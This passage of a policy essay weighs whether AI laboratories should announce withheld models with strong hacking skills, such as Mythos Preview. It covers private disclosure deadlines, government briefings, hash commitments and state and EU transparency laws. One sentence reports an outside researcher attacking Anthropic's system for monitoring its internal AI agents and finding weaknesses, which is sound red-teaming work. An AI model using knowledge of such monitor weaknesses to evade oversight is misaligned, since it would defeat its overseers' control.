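The nine-week column understates the benefit of Project Glasswing. Many partners had the model before April, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep attackers from using its hacking skills after June. If the safeguards worked, the partners' head start continued until adversaries found a substitute elsewhere, and the one-year column is more accurate. In the table, extending the head start from nine weeks to a year adds 37 percentage points if adversaries need a year to catch up, but 12 if they need three months.

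Slow repair does as much harm as fast rivals. Open-source maintainers were fixing about 3 percent of reported flaws each month, an annual repair rate (*μ*) of 0.36. Even with a full year to make repairs and the slow adversaries Commey assumes, the chance of repairing a given flaw in time is 20 percent.

Commey's model concerns who gets access, and it does not let an announcement change the defenders' rate, *μ*, or the adversaries' rate, *λ*. If the head start lasts until adversaries catch up, defenders' chance of finishing in time is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*), and the condition from the first section's worked example applies again. For the open-source maintainers, the chance without an announcement is 27 percent. If the news made them 20 percent faster and adversaries 10 percent faster, the chance would rise to 29 percent. If it made the maintainers 20 percent faster but adversaries 50 percent faster,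 the chance would fall to 23 percent.

Among the reactions to Mythos Preview, DeepSeek's fundraising is the best evidence that the announcement raised *λ* at all. The fundraising probably had little effect on attackers in 2026, because a laboratory that raises money mid-year still has to buy chips and train a model before anyone can misuse it.

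## Telling governments, testers or software makers instead of the public

AI laboratories usually have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they reveal little about them. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Laboratories can hold individual models back for longer. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it in December 2024, and the delay was about as long for Anthropic's first Mythos-class models.

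Laboratories hold back most of these models for reasons other than the harm they could do. Engineers need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. A laboratory may also prefer to keep a model that speeds up its own research. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases from one where a laboratory silently withholds a model because it is dangerous. The missing fission papers of 1940 stood out because physicists expected them, but nobody expects a laboratory to describe its newest internal model.

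### What critics fear from unannounced models

One worry is that a laboratory's internal models could be stolen. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a foreign government trying to catch up with American laboratories would have to steal their internal models, since the public ones are already months old. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models.

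Governments may also be unprepared for the theft of an undisclosed model. A foreign power that stole one could have a better hacking tool than any the American government uses to protect its networks. The America First Policy Institute adds that officials cannot see into companies that have never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence.

The third fear is that insiders could misuse a very capable model, or that power could concentrate inside a laboratory, and no one outside could object. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites both concerns.

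These fears are good reasons to tell somebody about the model, but weaker reasons to tell the public. Better security protects a model from theft, while an announcement may attract thieves. A private briefing can prepare a government. Unchecked power is harder to address privately, because a government that knows about the model may want a share of the power, so someone independent of both the developer and the government should know too.

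### Options between announcement and silence

A laboratory can tell some people and not others, or tell the public only part of what it knows.

| Option | Who learns what | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports to software makers, with a deadline | Makers learn of flaws in their own products | Details of the flaws until a repair is ready | The deadline arrives before the repair |
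| Briefings to governments | Officials learn what the model can do | The model's existence, unless somebody leaks it | Officials do nothing, or want the flaws for themselves |
| Outside testing with a published summary | Testers learn the details and the public learns the results | Methods and unrepaired flaws | Testers see only what the laboratory lets them see |
| Delayed publication | Everyone learns the facts, but later | Time for urgent repairs | A leak comes first, or the delay never ends |
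| A general warning | The public learns of a danger, but not the method or the model | The laboratory's lead | Too few people believe it to act |

Security researchers have long reported flaws privately and set a date after which they will publish, which gives the software's maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the limit at 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. A maker that is making progress on a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days.

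The shorter deadlines are risky because open-source maintainers have been slow to patch, recently fixing about 3 percent of reported flaws each month. At that rate, 91 percent would still be open after 90 days and 97 percent after 30. The true figures are probably better, especially for serious flaws, but many repairs would still miss the deadline. Anthropic would then have to publish details that help attackers, or grant so many exceptions that the deadline loses its force. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that were already past the 90-day limit.

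A maintainer who receives a report about one flaw may fix it and return to other work, unaware that attackers could soon have a tool that finds hundreds more. Anthropic labels the flaws that AI found, so maintainers who received enough reports would guess that a strong new model existed. A laboratory therefore cannot expect its model to stay secret for long if it reports flaws on a large scale.

Governments can prepare for a wider danger than any single software maker can. In May 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing on Mythos with company representatives, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial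 regulators, at the request of Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. By then, both Bailey and the committee knew what to ask about because of the public announcement. If Anthropic had stayed silent, it would have had to work out for itself which officials needed to know.

Private warnings can be believable, as the theory of private threats between states suggests, but officials may not pass them on. They cannot secretly warn thousands of hospitals and water companies, and their intelligence services may want some flaws left unfixed. American lawmakers asked for a plan that would sort AI discoveries into those to share with the public, with trusted defenders, or only with government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. The request suggests officials had no settled procedure for deciding whom to tell.

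Outside testing helps most with credibility. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. A laboratory can publish such figures, including its model's rate of false alarms, without naming any unrepaired flaws. Testers can also examine how a laboratory controls a model that only its staff use. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

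A published test of a named model is still an announcement, though a more believable one than the laboratory's own. Leaving out the name would help only a little, because so few companies could have built the model. Testers may also never see models that companies withhold. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that the American government's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release.

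Sometimes developers need only delay telling the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that laboratories first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, then publish the information a little later. The paper's reason is commercial, since early publication could alert competitors to a new training run.

In the first section's worked example, silence left 55 percent of flaws open when attackers arrived, while an immediate announcement that doubled the repair rate but cut the attackers' wait by a quarter left 41 percent. If the laboratory instead stays silent for three months, and its announcement then doubles the repair rate but cuts the remaining nine months by a quarter, the share still open is exp(−(0.05 × 3 + 0.10 × 6.75)), or 44 percent. Under these assumptions, a delayed announcement always gives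 a result between those of silence and an immediate announcement. It can beat both only if the laboratory uses the delay well, for instance by getting the worst flaws repaired before attackers start looking harder.

A general warning reveals the least. In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 companies predicted a rise in AI-enabled attacks without relying on any particular unreleased model. Such a letter gives rivals little they don't already know, but it gives sceptical software makers nothing to check. It probably works best alongside private reports that show individual makers the danger applies to their own products.

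### Proving a finding without revealing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could safely describe only a few in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash of a document, which lets a laboratory prove later that it had the document without revealing it now.

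A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The procedure has three steps:

1. The laboratory writes a document describing the flaw and runs it through the function.
2. It publishes the resulting string, the hash, and keeps the document secret.
3. After the repair, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the function on it and check that the result matches the earlier hash.

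Carlini and colleagues used a standard function called SHA-3 to produce 56-character strings from documents about security flaws. The documents covered, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

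The method works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash, or to find two documents with the same hash. With two such documents, one harmless and one impressive, a dishonest laboratory could choose later which to reveal. Finding them for a 56-character hash would take about 2¹¹² tries (5 × 10³³), or roughly 160 million years at a billion billion tries per second.

A hash also keeps a document secret only if outsiders cannot guess the document's exact text. If the document contained only the name of one of 1,000 programs, an attacker could hash all 1,000 names and see which one matched. The documents behind Anthropic's later hashes also describe the flaw, the time Anthropic created the record and the steps for reproducing the problem, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the exact text.

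By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries. Each entry contains only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainer. Anthropic then adds ratings of the flaw's severity. It names the software only when the disclosure period ends, so attackers cannot use the ledger to choose a target.

A hash proves that somebody had a document by the time the hash became public, but not that the flaw is severe or that an AI model found it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden files "could be empty". When Anthropic reveals a document, experts can test whether the flaw is real and judge how serious it is, but they still have to rely on Anthropic's account of how it was found. The document also includes the severity rating Claude gave at the time. Anthropic cannot quietly replace a bad rating with a better one, because the document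 would no longer match the hash.

The "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants independent proof of the timing needs a copy of the page saved at the time.

A laboratory could also publish thousands of hashes and reveal only the documents that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a hash and by marking the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the document, outsiders only ever see the hash and the date.

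The same method could support a private warning about a model. A laboratory could write down its test results, brief its government, publish a hash of the document and release the document itself a year later. This would show what the laboratory had known, but not whether officials had listened. Until the release, the hash would not help software makers fix anything, because its 56 characters would not reveal what the document said.

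### What secrecy among Glasswing's partners cost

Project Glasswing was public, but at first its partners had to keep much of what they found confidential. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that the partners had asked for this protection because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic said it had never had a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement but had written confidentiality protections into its contracts with partners.

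In the week before 18 May, about five weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code. They could tell other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules about giving software makers time to make repairs.

*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes the congressman's letter asking that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. The smaller organisations had no say in the confidentiality terms but would suffer if a warning came late.

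Gottheimer's letter probably did not cause the change, although his office presented the change as a response to it. Quartz (2026) dates the letter to 18 May, after Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms. Regulators, who according to The Next Web had been pressing for the same thing in private, may have had more influence.

The change is good evidence that Anthropic came to think the secrecy did more harm than good. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the secrecy did, because nobody has published a count of the warnings that partners delayed. Quartz reports that findings from banks with access were reaching smaller banks without it, so information was being shared in at least one industry.

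The partners' fear of attack was also reasonable, since criminals would know where to look if a hospital were named as having just found hundreds of flaws. The new terms let each partner decide what to share, so it could warn others about a flaw in common software without revealing which of its own systems were vulnerable.

The episode also gives one reason to announce a restricted-access programme rather than keep it secret. Gottheimer could object to the confidentiality terms only because he knew Project Glasswing existed. A secret programme could have had the same terms, and the smaller hospitals would not have known there was anything to ask for.

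### What current rules leave to the laboratory

As of December 2026, none of the main American or European rules on advanced AI clearly requires a laboratory to tell the public about a dangerous model that only its own staff use. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party for use. Sharing the model mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate it does not trigger this requirement.

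This limits how secret a programme like Project Glasswing can be. Partners who use a model to secure their own software are probably doing more than evaluating it, so the developer would have to publish a report even if every partner had signed a confidentiality agreement. Some partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it. The law allows that if their main purpose was evaluation, but the line between evaluation and other use is unclear.

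The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined in the law as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning that its model helps human criminals write attacks, which was a large part of the worry about Mythos. The developer may also remove details to protect cybersecurity or public safety, but must normally describe the kind of information removed and why.

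The same large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about an unannounced, withheld model without the public finding out. A company with little revenue does not have to send these summaries, and if nobody outside the company uses its model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. Safe Superintelligence is presumably in this position.

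Under this law, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Discovering that a model is dangerous does not count as an incident, and neither does the theft of a model unless it leads to death, injury or another listed harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a withheld model, the laboratory might have no duty under the law to report the theft.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can decline to discuss a withheld model, but falsely denying a catastrophic danger or knowingly exaggerating one could be illegal. The law also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

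New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in December. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March that bring it close to California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical transparency reports. New York will also require quarterly summaries on internal use. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a developer in New York needs the regulator's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California it can set a reasonable one itself.

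Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government the power to check their claims. The checking is still weak. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California does not require laboratories to undergo audits, though in September Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

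Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a report on each covered model, including how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds that the code does not specify which facts about internal use companies should disclose or make public. The code also ties the report to putting a model on the European market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory may not need one.

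The America First Policy Institute argues that Washington's June 2026 order on voluntary testing does not cover models intended only for internal use, although the order's wording on models "under development" leaves some doubt. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor may learn about a withheld model, but hiring one does not commit a company to telling the public.

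The America First Policy Institute proposes extending voluntary testing to undisclosed models, requiring companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly on what these models can do. All three options would inform the government and let the company decide whether to make a public announcement.
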